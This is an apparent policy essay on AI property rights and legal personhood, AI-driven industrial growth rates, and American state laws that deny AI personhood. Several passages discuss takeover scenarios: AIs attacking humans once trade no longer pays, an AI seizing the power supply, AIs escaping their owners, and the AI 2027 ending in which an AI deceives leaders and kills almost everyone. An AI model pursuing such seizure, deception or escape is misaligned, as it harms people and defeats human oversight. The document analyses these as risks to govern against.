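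A more serious weakness is that the prize for attacking never grows. In the three-round example, an attacker in the last round finishes with 10 in total, as though the war had wiped out the 8 it had already earned. If it kept the 8 and added the 10, it would have 18, compared with 12 for trading. Both sides would then plan to attack in the last round and, by the same backward reasoning, in every earlier one. Salib and Goldstein could answer that wars destroy wealth and that real trade has no known last round, as they assume in the long game. But when trade makes both sides rich, the winner of a war takes some of that wealth too.

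### What people would still have to sell

Trade keeps the peace only if people can offer AIs something. Salib and Goldstein think they still could, even after AIs do every job better, because of comparative advantage. They describe a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour, at a cost of $500 in lost fees. An accountant would take a full hour but charge only $300, so the lawyer saves money by hiring the accountant.

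In their other example, an AI wants only to discover prime numbers. It could use robots to maintain its servers, but if it is short of computer chips, controlling the robots would take chip time away from finding primes. It would do better to hire human technicians and pay them with, say, the formula for a vaccine. Since there are infinitely many primes, this trade could continue however clever the AI became.

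The result changes if the scarce resource is energy. People need energy to live and use more of it than a robot would for the same work. According to the paper itself, an AI short of energy would do best to seize the power supply and let people starve. The outcome therefore depends on which resource is scarce, which could change from one decade to the next. AI-run factories would need electricity, metal and land, which people also need, so industrial growth looks more like this dangerous case than like the case of the prime-number AI. People could also sell the land and mines they own, but they could sell each only once.

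People would also have to keep learning new jobs. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the situation of American workers left behind when production moved to China in the early 2000s, and warn that AI could make human skills obsolete in years instead of decades.

The two-player game probably overstates what an attacker would lose. In the model, a successful attack on humans ends all trade. Salib and Goldstein defend treating AIs as a single player by arguing that the first very capable AI might exist as millions of copies with identical goals. But if many different AIs ran the economy, those that attacked humans could still trade with one another afterwards and would lose only their trade with humans.

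### Courts, and wars that one side can win cheaply

The sales contract worked because a court could take money from whoever broke it. Once AIs are the richer and stronger party, the judgments that matter most are those against them. Salib and Goldstein accept that no contract can stop a party from capturing or destroying the courts. They rely instead on judges, police officers and officials enforcing the law by default because each expects the others to. That reasonably describes a state with human staff, but if AI has replaced the staff, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, a court's order against an AI takes effect only if other AIs carry it out.

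There is decent historical evidence that trade promotes peace, but it concerns people. Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other and which have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A survey of research found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. None of these groups could copy itself or do entirely without the other's labour. One of the article's examples of a Thucydides Trap is the First World War, which broke out among countries that traded heavily with one another.

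War must also be destructive. In another example, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. But suppose the AIs would win nine times out of ten and the war would destroy only 5%. The AIs could then expect 85.5% from fighting, and humans 9.5%. Both sides could still do better with a peaceful deal, but it might leave humans with a tenth of the resources.

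Salib and Goldstein concede that rights make no difference in the extreme case of an AI that can win at no cost and needs nothing from anyone, and that people would then be "dead either way". In less extreme cases, their model predicts peace but not what people will own.

### AIs that become rich, and the conditions on their rights

Salib and Goldstein expect that AIs with these rights might amass significant wealth. They regard this as dangerous mainly if an AI could turn the wealth into enough power to defeat humans easily. They do not address how elections would change if AIs came to own most property, and none of the duties they propose limits how much an AI may own. They hope that people would become rich too, since AIs might pay well for human work, but they say that nothing guarantees it. Because the model treats "humans" as one player, a deal that enriched only a few thousand owners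 of computers would count as a gain for humanity.

Salib and Goldstein would, however, attach many conditions. AIs would have no right to improve themselves, because a sudden leap in ability could make humans regret the bargain and attack. They would have no right to copy themselves without oversight, since their numbers could soon far exceed the human population. They would also have no general right to privacy, because wars often start when each side misjudges the other's strength. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on giving AIs the vote, but they observe that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship have secure contracts and property even where they can't vote.

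Legal duties would come with the rights:

- An AI could not increase its own capabilities without human oversight, and perhaps could not get better at certain jobs that people still do best.
- It could not buy weapons or political influence.
- It would have to disclose information to regulators, log what it uses computing power for, and hand over copies of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

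An AI that broke these rules would face penalties far larger than the immediate harm, in proportion to how much the violation had helped it become ungovernable. People would also keep some way to make war damaging for AIs, such as an imperfect off-switch or a mechanism that would cripple advanced chip production after an attack.

The most useful idea here for a government is that property gives a regulator something to take away. A regulator can take away an AI's bank account or trading licence, but a fine has no effect on an AI that owns nothing. However, humans have to enforce all these conditions, and the rule against buying political influence may be the hardest, because courts might extend companies' free-speech rights to AIs.

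Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, as soon as AIs can use them to their own benefit and well before they become dangerous. Humans would give something up by doing this, so it would show that they mean to cooperate. To the objection that such rights might prove impossible to withdraw, Salib and Goldstein reply that the need to withdraw them would probably arise after AIs had done something frightening, and that people would then unite against the AIs. This reply fails for a handover in which nothing visibly goes wrong. If the AI-owned motor factory pays its taxes and sells good motors, no frightening event occurs, and more people depend on the factory each year. Relying on withdrawal also creates a tension, because AIs have less reason to trust rights that humans can easily revoke.

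### Machine corporations and the "rights monster"

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, oppose giving AI these rights. They examine whether AI could qualify as a natural person, as humans do, or as a juristic person, as companies do.

They argue that natural personhood requires a unified and lasting consciousness whose experiences can be good or bad. They think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if an AI of the present kind, running as a swarm, were conscious, it would have the wrong sort of consciousness for personhood. These objections don't apply to Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, which is that such rights would make humans safer whether or not AIs feel anything.

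The rest of the paper does answer them. Hoel and Aguirre trace the legal convenience of juristic personhood to a commentary on church law by Pope Innocent IV in 1250. He accepted that monasteries had certain rights, but of a different kind from those of beings with souls. Hoel and Aguirre fear that a state will now extend juristic personhood to machine corporations, which are companies run entirely by AI. Delaware is already considering one form of machine corporation.

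In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel argues that an AI running a company would immediately gain the use of the many rights of persons that companies have accumulated over several centuries, although nobody had voted to give rights to AI. It could pay for election campaigns through super PACs, the American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. It could also campaign for further rights more effectively than an ordinary company can, because people sympathise more easily with a talking machine and the machine can plead its own case. Eventually, AIs would hold the rights of natural persons. If these included the vote, AIs would soon outvote humanity by copying themselves. Hoel thinks this loss of control follows from the purpose of rights, which is to free their holders from control.

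Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control AI systems, that every AI be registered, and that its decisions be readable by humans in court so that nobody can use it to avoid liability. They also recommend that developers build "qualiaphobic" AI, a term from *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience. In *Introducing* (2026), Hoel compares such systems to materials that repel water. Engineers would design the systems so that no theory of consciousness, present or future, could count them as conscious. Refusing them rights would then wrong nobody. Designing for theories that nobody has yet written is very hard, but the other three recommendations don't depend on it.

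Human control is the most important of the four because, unlike a ban on AI ownership, it would cover the second-stage motor factory. However, a director might technically comply by signing without reading. Registration would let a court identify which system made a decision, and a readable record could show why that system shipped a batch of faulty motors, provided that the record gives the AI's actual reasons.

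### How much of the slope is real

The history of companies partly supports the slippery-slope argument that economic rights lead to political ones. The Future of Life Institute, in *Should AIs be people too*, separates "thin" personhood, the power to own, contract and sue, from "thick" personhood, which adds political rights such as free speech and the vote. American companies already have freedom of speech. For this reason, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, compare robot rights to corporate rights, which they argue have weakened workers, consumers and voters. But no American company votes in federal elections, however rich it is.

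Companies are already testing whether AI output counts as protected speech. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describes a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. It claimed this right for its human users, not for the chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway did not accept that argument. OpenAI has since pleaded free speech in a suit over the suicide of a sixteen-year-old. By Hoel and Aguirre's own count, at least four American states prohibit AI personhood.

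Giving AI systems rights does not inevitably mean losing control of them. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law would permit a mandatory off-switch even for an AI that counted as a natural person with a right to go on existing. The switch would have to suspend the AI reversibly, storing its weights and current state, and someone would have to review the suspension periodically. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Even if the law allows suspension, a government that depends on the AI may hesitate to use the switch. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a shutdown counts as an attack, so the off-switch would be compatible with peaceful trade only if AIs believed that people would switch them on again.

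Hoel and Aguirre have good evidence for the first steps of their argument but very little for the last. Once a state lets an AI run a company with no human in charge, the AI can use the company's powers, including spending on elections, without any further change in the law. But Hoel and Aguirre assume that AIs would go on to gain the right to vote, and the history of companies doesn't fully support their conclusion that "almost any rights" lead to disempowerment. Still, people could be disempowered even if AIs never vote, because a few very rich companies that no human can overrule could use political spending to take most of the influence that voters have now.

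### Granting rights on terms, or refusing them

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs hold rights but set terms for what they must disclose, what they may not buy, and what they lose if they disobey. Hoel and Aguirre would continue to refuse AIs those rights. Both positions support disclosure, since a register and readable decisions would help enforce either policy.

For now, refusing to grant AI systems property rights is the safer policy. A state that refuses can still grant them later, but once it has granted them, property owners, employees and customers may oppose any reversal. Salib and Goldstein's reasoning partly supports waiting. They class today's AI systems as low-power, meaning too weak to resist human control, and say that giving such systems rights would do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. By waiting, a state mainly gives up the chance to show good faith early.

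Refusing AIs property rights, however, does nothing about AIs that control property they don't own, and it gives courts no way to deter a capable AI that has escaped its owner. Refusal is also only a temporary policy, because the case for trading with AIs gets much stronger if they become powerful enough to threaten people. Salib and Goldstein admit that it will be hard to tell when that point is near. A government that means to refuse until then would need to draft its conditions in advance and have enough human inspectors and judges to enforce them against a party richer than the state.

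## Growth models of AI-run industry and the time they leave for a response

A government that refuses property rights to AI for now, and means to draft its conditions before AI becomes powerful, has to guess how long it has. That depends partly on how fast AI-run industry could grow. Some researchers expect an industrial explosion, in which AI-directed robots and factories build more robots and factories, and physical output rises very fast. They measure its speed by the doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as the number of robots takes to double. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economists' models in which capital can "self-replicate" like this. These models typically predict faster growth and a smaller share of income for workers.

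### From AI-directed workers to very small machines

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought divide the growth of AI-run industry into three phases. They expect this growth to start after AI has taken over most thinking work, because physical tasks are harder to automate and robots improve more slowly than software. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robots take perhaps one to four years.

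In the phase of AI-directed human labour, people do the physical work and an AI tells them what to do and how. Davidson and Hadshar think the best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as the average worker, and that AI instruction could bring most workers close to the best. Better-run firms would add to the gain. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could move into manual work, roughly doubling that workforce. Together these changes might raise physical output about tenfold.

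Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the tenfold figure is a rough guess. Even if the workforce doubled, each worker would have to produce five times as much as now to reach it. Doubling the workforce would also be hard, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and some former office workers might prefer unemployment benefits to manual work. The gain would come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. During this phase AI makes the decisions but people still do the manual work, so a strike can still stop a factory.

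Robot factories would remove that limit. When Davidson and Hadshar were writing, the number of robots in the world had last doubled in about six years. They tentatively estimate that with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, the doubling time would be closer to a year than to a month or a decade.

One reason to expect such a short doubling time is that a capable robot could pay for itself quickly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It saves about $5,000 a week, so it pays for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues from similar returns that the number of robots could double within months, even if robots' own earnings paid for all the new ones. But the payback time leaves out physical delays, since a company that can afford a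 million robots still has to wait for the steel, motors and power stations.

Growth could also speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Across the economy, production has to double about three times before costs halve, and Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots would need between one and five doublings. Halving the cost of a robot doubles the growth rate. Suppose robots at first double every year and their cost halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months and the three after that take nine months. If this continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so some physical limit must stop it earlier.

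That limit might be very high if industry moved on to nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building. Small things are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface for their size through which to take in material. Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a guide to the maximum speed. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that does so in under ten minutes. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. These organisms show that matter can copy itself this quickly, but nobody knows how to design something that reproduces as fast as a fruit fly and can also make industrial goods such as electric motors.

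### Binder's calculation from American industry

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, starts from data on existing factories instead. He uses the United States government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and official figures on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

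Suppose an economy makes a single product and uses up half of every dollar of output on materials and on replacing worn-out machines, leaving 50 cents for new capacity. If it takes 80 cents of equipment to produce another dollar of output a year, capacity grows at 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63 a year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate, which gives 1.1 years.

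With 400 industries, the materials have to balance for every product at once. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of posts setting out the method, looks for a mix of outputs x that satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

A holds the inputs each industry uses per dollar of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment and K the equipment the industry needs. The economy's maximum growth rate, g, is the rate at which all industries can grow together if nothing goes to consumers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. With the American data and free labour, g is 0.61 a year, which again gives a doubling time of 1.1 years. In an economy growing this fast, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% today, and construction makes up almost 20%, compared with 5%.

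Binder then makes the assumptions less generous one at a time. The doubling times below are converted into months, and each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Costs included | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment only, with free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Dearer mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
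| Construction and delivery time | 18 months | 14 months |
| Consumption of roughly half the output | 36 months | 26 months |

The choice of how much to consume matters most. In Binder's article, an economy that reinvests half its output would have a shorter doubling time of 20 months, and the goods reaching people would double at that rate too. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because extra factories are little use without workers to staff them.

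Results are similar for other rich countries. Across the OECD countries with usable data, the average doubling time with free labour is 1.3 years, and the longest is Germany's, at 1.8 years. Binder's estimate matches the one by Davidson and Hadshar, but the two are not fully independent, since Davidson commented on Binder's drafts and both estimates assume full automation.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets production methods change and gets a doubling time of four to eight months without any new technology. Factories without people don't need offices, canteens or payroll departments. Old methods also become attractive again when robot labour is almost free and machinery is scarce. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used more workers and less machinery per ton than a modern one.

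All these figures show what the equipment would allow, and nothing in history comes close to them. A growth rate of 0.61 means that output rises by 84% in a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites China as an encouraging example, since it sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached about 15%, but the paper's threshold for explosive growth is only 30%. It also estimates a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before world growth speeds up tenfold. That estimate is crude because it is based on roughly one such bottleneck since farming began. A forum user who reposted Binder's interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, fairly noted that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

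### Why the first doubling would be slow

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow this fast immediately. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change industry by industry while holding people's consumption at its present level. Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to build. In the model, if plants keep their present hours, energy output doubles in 4.3 years, again in less than two years, and a third time in about eighteen months. Running plants day and night shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction times lengthen it again to about four years.

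Low investment would delay the process less than one might expect. In a simpler model, the whole economy's output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into the automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%.

Governments might have several years to respond after full automation becomes possible, though the economic totals they usually watch would barely reflect it at first. Suppose an automated sector starts at 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year. After five years it would equal only about 3% of the original economy, but after ten it would be as large as everything else was at the start. A legislature that waited until the sector reached 3% would have used half of those ten years.

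Rising prices might be an earlier warning. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds that interest rates might rise sharply, leaving people who had lost well-paid jobs unable to refinance their debts. Higher prices and unpaid mortgages would get politicians' attention, although voters might demand cheaper loans rather than rules for robot factories.

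### How far industry grows before a law arrives

If output doubles every T months and a rule takes effect L months after a problem appears, output grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) in the meantime. Two years is a reasonable L for a major law, since the European Union's AI Act allowed about that long for its phase-in alone. An official who already has the necessary power might act in three months.

| Doubling time | Growth during a 24-month response | Growth during a 3-month response |
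|---|---|---|
| 72 months, as for robots recently | 1.26 times | 1.03 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 1.19 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 1.41 times |

If parliament starts work on a law when there are 1,000 AI-run factories, there will be 1,260, 4,000 or 16,000 by the time the law takes effect, depending on the growth rate. In the fastest case, a hundred inspectors who started with ten factories each would have 160 each. If growth speeds up, so that the doubling time falls from twelve months to six after the first year, output grows eightfold in two years instead of fourfold.

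The formula measures size, which is only part of the difficulty. A court can issue the same order to a company after it has grown sixteenfold as before, but by then the company is harder to do without and has more money for lawyers.

If legislators pass a law in advance, L no longer includes the time spent on drafting and voting. The law then needs a trigger that officials can measure without long argument, such as the number of robots a company runs or the electricity its plants use. But legislators have to write the law before they know what AI-run factories will look like.

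Delegated powers work better when something unexpected happens. A regulator who can already suspend a factory's licence doesn't have to predict every reason for doing so. But voters have less direct control over her than over the legislature, and a company can use the courts to stretch a three-month process to two years. A legislature could reduce both problems by letting her suspend a licence immediately for a limited time and requiring its own approval for any extension.

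Slow government is less dangerous if licences expire by default. A permanent licence lets a factory expand until somebody intervenes, while one that expires every six months stops the expansion unless an official renews it. However, officials responsible for 160 factories each may renew every licence without checking.

### Special economic zones in *AI 2027*

Governments might also choose to remove these powers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and three other co-authors in 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are in an arms race by mid-2028. Both set up special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where "AI acts as central planner and red tape is waived". Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers move to the zones for high pay, and an AI uses smartphones and augmented-reality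 glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories. This is the phase of AI-directed labour that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

In the scenario, the zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Their economy would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves with everything, but it doubles faster because they can buy from the ordinary economy. The zones fill up by late 2029, and governments open more around the world, with little resistance because early investors have become trillionaires. Leaders and managers carry on in their roles, described as a charade, until the AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

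In *AI 2027*, production reaches a million robots a month, or twelve million a year, about six months after the zones open. In Binder's model, it takes around four years of full automation to accumulate twenty million robots. Binder also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand rose dramatically. The *AI 2027* figure is within that range but comes more than a year sooner. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that industry converts about five times as fast as it did in the Second World War because a million superintelligent systems direct the work. They call this a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain.

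Their argument for yearly doubling is simpler than Binder's. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and the factory probably weighs well under a million tons. A factory can therefore produce its own weight in less than a year. The argument leaves out the mines, steel mills and power stations that supply the factory, which Binder's tables include, so the agreement between the two results is partly luck.

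*AI 2027* is a forecast, not a proposal. The forecasters hope it turns out wrong, and they have revised their dates several times. A note they added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the thinking work that people do. Their median estimates, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to 75%. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

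In November the forecasts moved earlier again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that an AI company will probably be able to do without its human researchers sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. These updates concern AI research and give no new date for the zones, which would also require governments to change the law.

The zones are the most useful part of the scenario for a legislature because they matter whichever forecast dates are right. A government that waives permits inside a zone gives up the powers that would let officials act within three months, in the place where industry grows fastest. It could instead write an expiry date and a capacity limit into the law that creates the zone, before there are factory owners there to lobby against them.

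### Materials, energy and permits

The supply of raw materials is the most obvious physical objection to the industrial explosion, and copper is a hard case. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would mean mining about as much again as in all of history. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and would fall to 0.37% after one doubling of the economy. If the economy grew to ten times its current size, miners would be nearing the point at which copper is bound up in ordinary rock and takes vastly more energy to extract.

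Binder replies that industry could switch to aluminium, which is far more plentiful. An aluminium-wound motor is about 1.3 times as large and heavy as a copper one, which the motor factory's customers could mostly accept. Mining is only about 1% of output, so higher mining costs don't slow the economy much. Binder estimates that metal depletion would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. This answer is fairly convincing for the first few doublings, which matter most to a government deciding what to do.

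Energy is a harder problem. Building enough equipment for an economy four times today's size would largely use up the world's oil. Coal would last, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. With plants running day and night, switching to solar power and batteries at the costs Binder projects for 2030 would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 17. The solar figure assumes only four hours of battery storage, and a reader objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply. More storage would slow growth further, but neither Binder nor the reader calculates by how much.

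Construction takes time whatever the energy source. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Concrete still has to set, and a new chip factory needs months of adjustment before most of its chips work. In Binder's model, a two-year delay before each building becomes useful lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to about 17.

Permits are different because governments decide how long they take. Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory delay. But the main result of Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* is roughly yearly doubling even under heavy regulation. Delay alone may do little to slow growth, because firms that expect to wait two years for a permit can apply two years early, with little money tied up in the meantime.

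A limit on the number of permits would do much more. Suppose an industry has 1,000 factories and would double every year, but an agency approves only 1,000 new factories a year. The limit makes no difference in the first year, but after four years there are 5,000 factories instead of 16,000. Companies would respond by building larger factories, so the limit would have to apply to capacity or electricity use. An understaffed permit office might impose such a limit by accident, which helps explain why the governments in *AI 2027* waive red tape.

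Binder doubts that any country would keep such a limit for long, because production would move to the next state or to China, and a country that started two years earlier would have four times the output. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building up industry. Competition is a strong reason to expect some country to allow rapid growth. But it doesn't necessarily force every country to do so, because a new industrial base also needs imported chips, robots and machine tools, and the countries that make them can refuse to sell.

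### Do people and organisations set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute the timetable in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They still agree that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

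Running a factory involves both kinds of task. Before a board lets an AI make the open-ended decisions, it has to find insurers, rewrite contracts and persuade its own managers. If every company has to do this, T will stay long for years after AI is technically able to do the work.

Binder accepts that adoption could take time but thinks this would only postpone the explosion. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and compared with that uncertainty "a few years of diffusion is a rounding error". Binder also argues that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or railways, because they could step into existing jobs. If AI couldn't do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining task and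 want to do it.

A few years may matter little in a forecast of the century, but they are most of the time available to a legislature that needs two years to pass a law. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could therefore be right about the next decade even if Binder is right about what comes after it. Present evidence can't settle the matter. The number of robots has been doubling every six years and the economy about every twenty, which is what we would expect either if organisations set the pace or if AI isn't good enough yet.

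New companies are the most likely exception to slow organisational change. A new robot factory in a special zone has no managers to persuade or old routines to replace, although it still needs land, customers and a grid connection. Governments could therefore learn most about how fast AI-run industry will grow by tracking how many such factories open and how quickly they expand, instead of waiting for national output to rise.

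The two views lead to different priorities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge governments to reform their institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Someone who expects yearly doubling would put more effort into emergency powers. A law that takes effect only when AI-run industry passes a set size is reasonable on either view. If growth is slow, the law will restrict almost nobody for years, and legislators will have time to correct it.

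## Laws that deny AI legal personhood and property, and their gaps

In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested giving AI an "electronic personality", a legal status of its own, reasoning that autonomous robots may not fit existing legal categories. Its resolution was not binding, and no EU law followed it. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, later reports and declarations have warned about the dangers of treating AI as if it were human. Brensing (2026) notes in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that the EU's AI Act treats AI systems as tools under human control and deliberately leaves out the question of a separate legal status.

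The EU dropped the idea of granting AI legal personhood, but four American states have outlawed it. Their laws intervene before any AI owns anything, when it is easiest to do so. Their effect on a factory that an AI already runs would depend on their wording.

### Bans in four American states

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. The text reproduced in *Idaho Legislation* has two sentences. One denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", and the other preserves the status of corporations and other legal entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of these bills, traces the early ones mainly to opposition to the "rights of nature" movement, which seeks legal personhood for rivers and other natural things.

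North Dakota's ban on legal personhood for AI became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* reported that the ban's supporters had pointed to news stories about an AI with a non-voting seat on a company's board. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, animals, land, plants or the weather.

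Tennessee has enacted a law under which the word "person" in its statutes does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any machine. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the Senate passed the bill by 26 votes to 6 on 6 April 2026, the House passed it by 93 to 2 two days later, and it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April. The sponsors had originally wanted to define "life" and "natural person" as well, but LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the Senate cut the bill down to the exclusion of AI and machines. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts the bill as law, while The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists it as pending.

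Oklahoma nearly became the fifth state to deny AI legal personhood. Its House passed the bill by 94 to 2 on 23 March 2026 and a Senate committee approved it in April, according to PRIA's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026). The bill stalled before a full Senate vote, and the legislature adjourned in May. Ungovr, a website on state law, lists a data privacy act as the only measure related to AI that Oklahoma enacted.

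A Missouri House committee drafted a much longer bill, the *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, to apply from 28 August 2026. Missouri was not among the states with a ban when AI Frontiers counted them in September. By then, legislators had introduced such bills in twelve states.

Kentucky may be the next state to deny AI legal personhood. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat in the state's House, announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The bill is also meant to stop people from escaping responsibility for a crime on the grounds that they used AI to commit it (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

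### Ohio's House Bill 469, clause by clause

Ohio's bill goes well beyond the four laws in force. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced it in September 2025, and it will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first. The table shows how the main clauses of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would apply to the motor factory.

| Clause | What it would stop | What it would leave |
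|---|---|---|
| No AI is a person | The AI suing or signing contracts in its own name | The company, which stays a person whoever or whatever runs it |
| No AI may be an officer, director or manager | Appointing the AI as plant manager | A human manager who approves whatever the AI decides |
| No AI may own property | Deeds, bank accounts or shares in the AI's name | A company that owns the factory and follows the AI |
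| An AI's assets belong to the person responsible for it | The AI keeping the profit as its own | The company keeping the profit |
| Owners and users answer for harm | Blaming the AI in court | A company too poor to pay |
| Owners must supervise risky AI | Leaving dangerous robots unwatched | Dispute over how much supervision is enough |
| Owners must report serious accidents | Concealing a death or major property damage at the plant | Any loss of control that causes no serious injury or damage |

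In the first stage, when an AI only schedules the robots, the bill would change little. It defines AI broadly enough to include software that follows fixed rules, so the company would have to supervise the scheduler, which the plant manager already does.

The second stage, in which the AI manages the plant for human shareholders, is a harder case. The bill's property clause refuses to recognise AI systems as legal entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property. This denies the AI a legal status but does not forbid a company to let an AI make its decisions. The next sentence of the bill assigns an owner to assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system", so the drafters evidently expected AI to manage property.

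The ban on AIs holding company offices is more likely to limit their control. An AI may not "serve as" a manager or in a "similar role", and a court could decide that an AI which buys the copper and sets the prices is doing so. Even then, the bill only voids the appointment. It sets no fine and assigns no agency to enforce the ban. If a human holds the title and signs what the AI proposes, the AI has no appointment to void.

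The supervision clause would do more. If a robot crushed a worker's hand, she could argue that directors who saw one page of figures a month had failed to maintain "proper oversight and control measures". The threat of losing such a case might persuade the company to keep engineers who understand the plant. But a court would decide what counts as proper only after somebody had been hurt, so a factory that ran safely for ten years could go that long without a court reviewing its oversight.

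In the third stage, the clause on assets can leave the factory with the company that the AI runs. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the legislature's official summary, confirms that a "person" under the bill's definitions can be a company, although supporters describe the bill as keeping humans responsible. If the AI runs a company and the company operates the AI, the company is the person responsible and keeps the assets. The Missouri House of Representatives explicitly assigned assets to human individuals "or legally recognized organizations". The Ohio clause also does not rank the developer, the deployer and the operator of an AI, so the firm that wrote the factory's software might claim a share of the motors.

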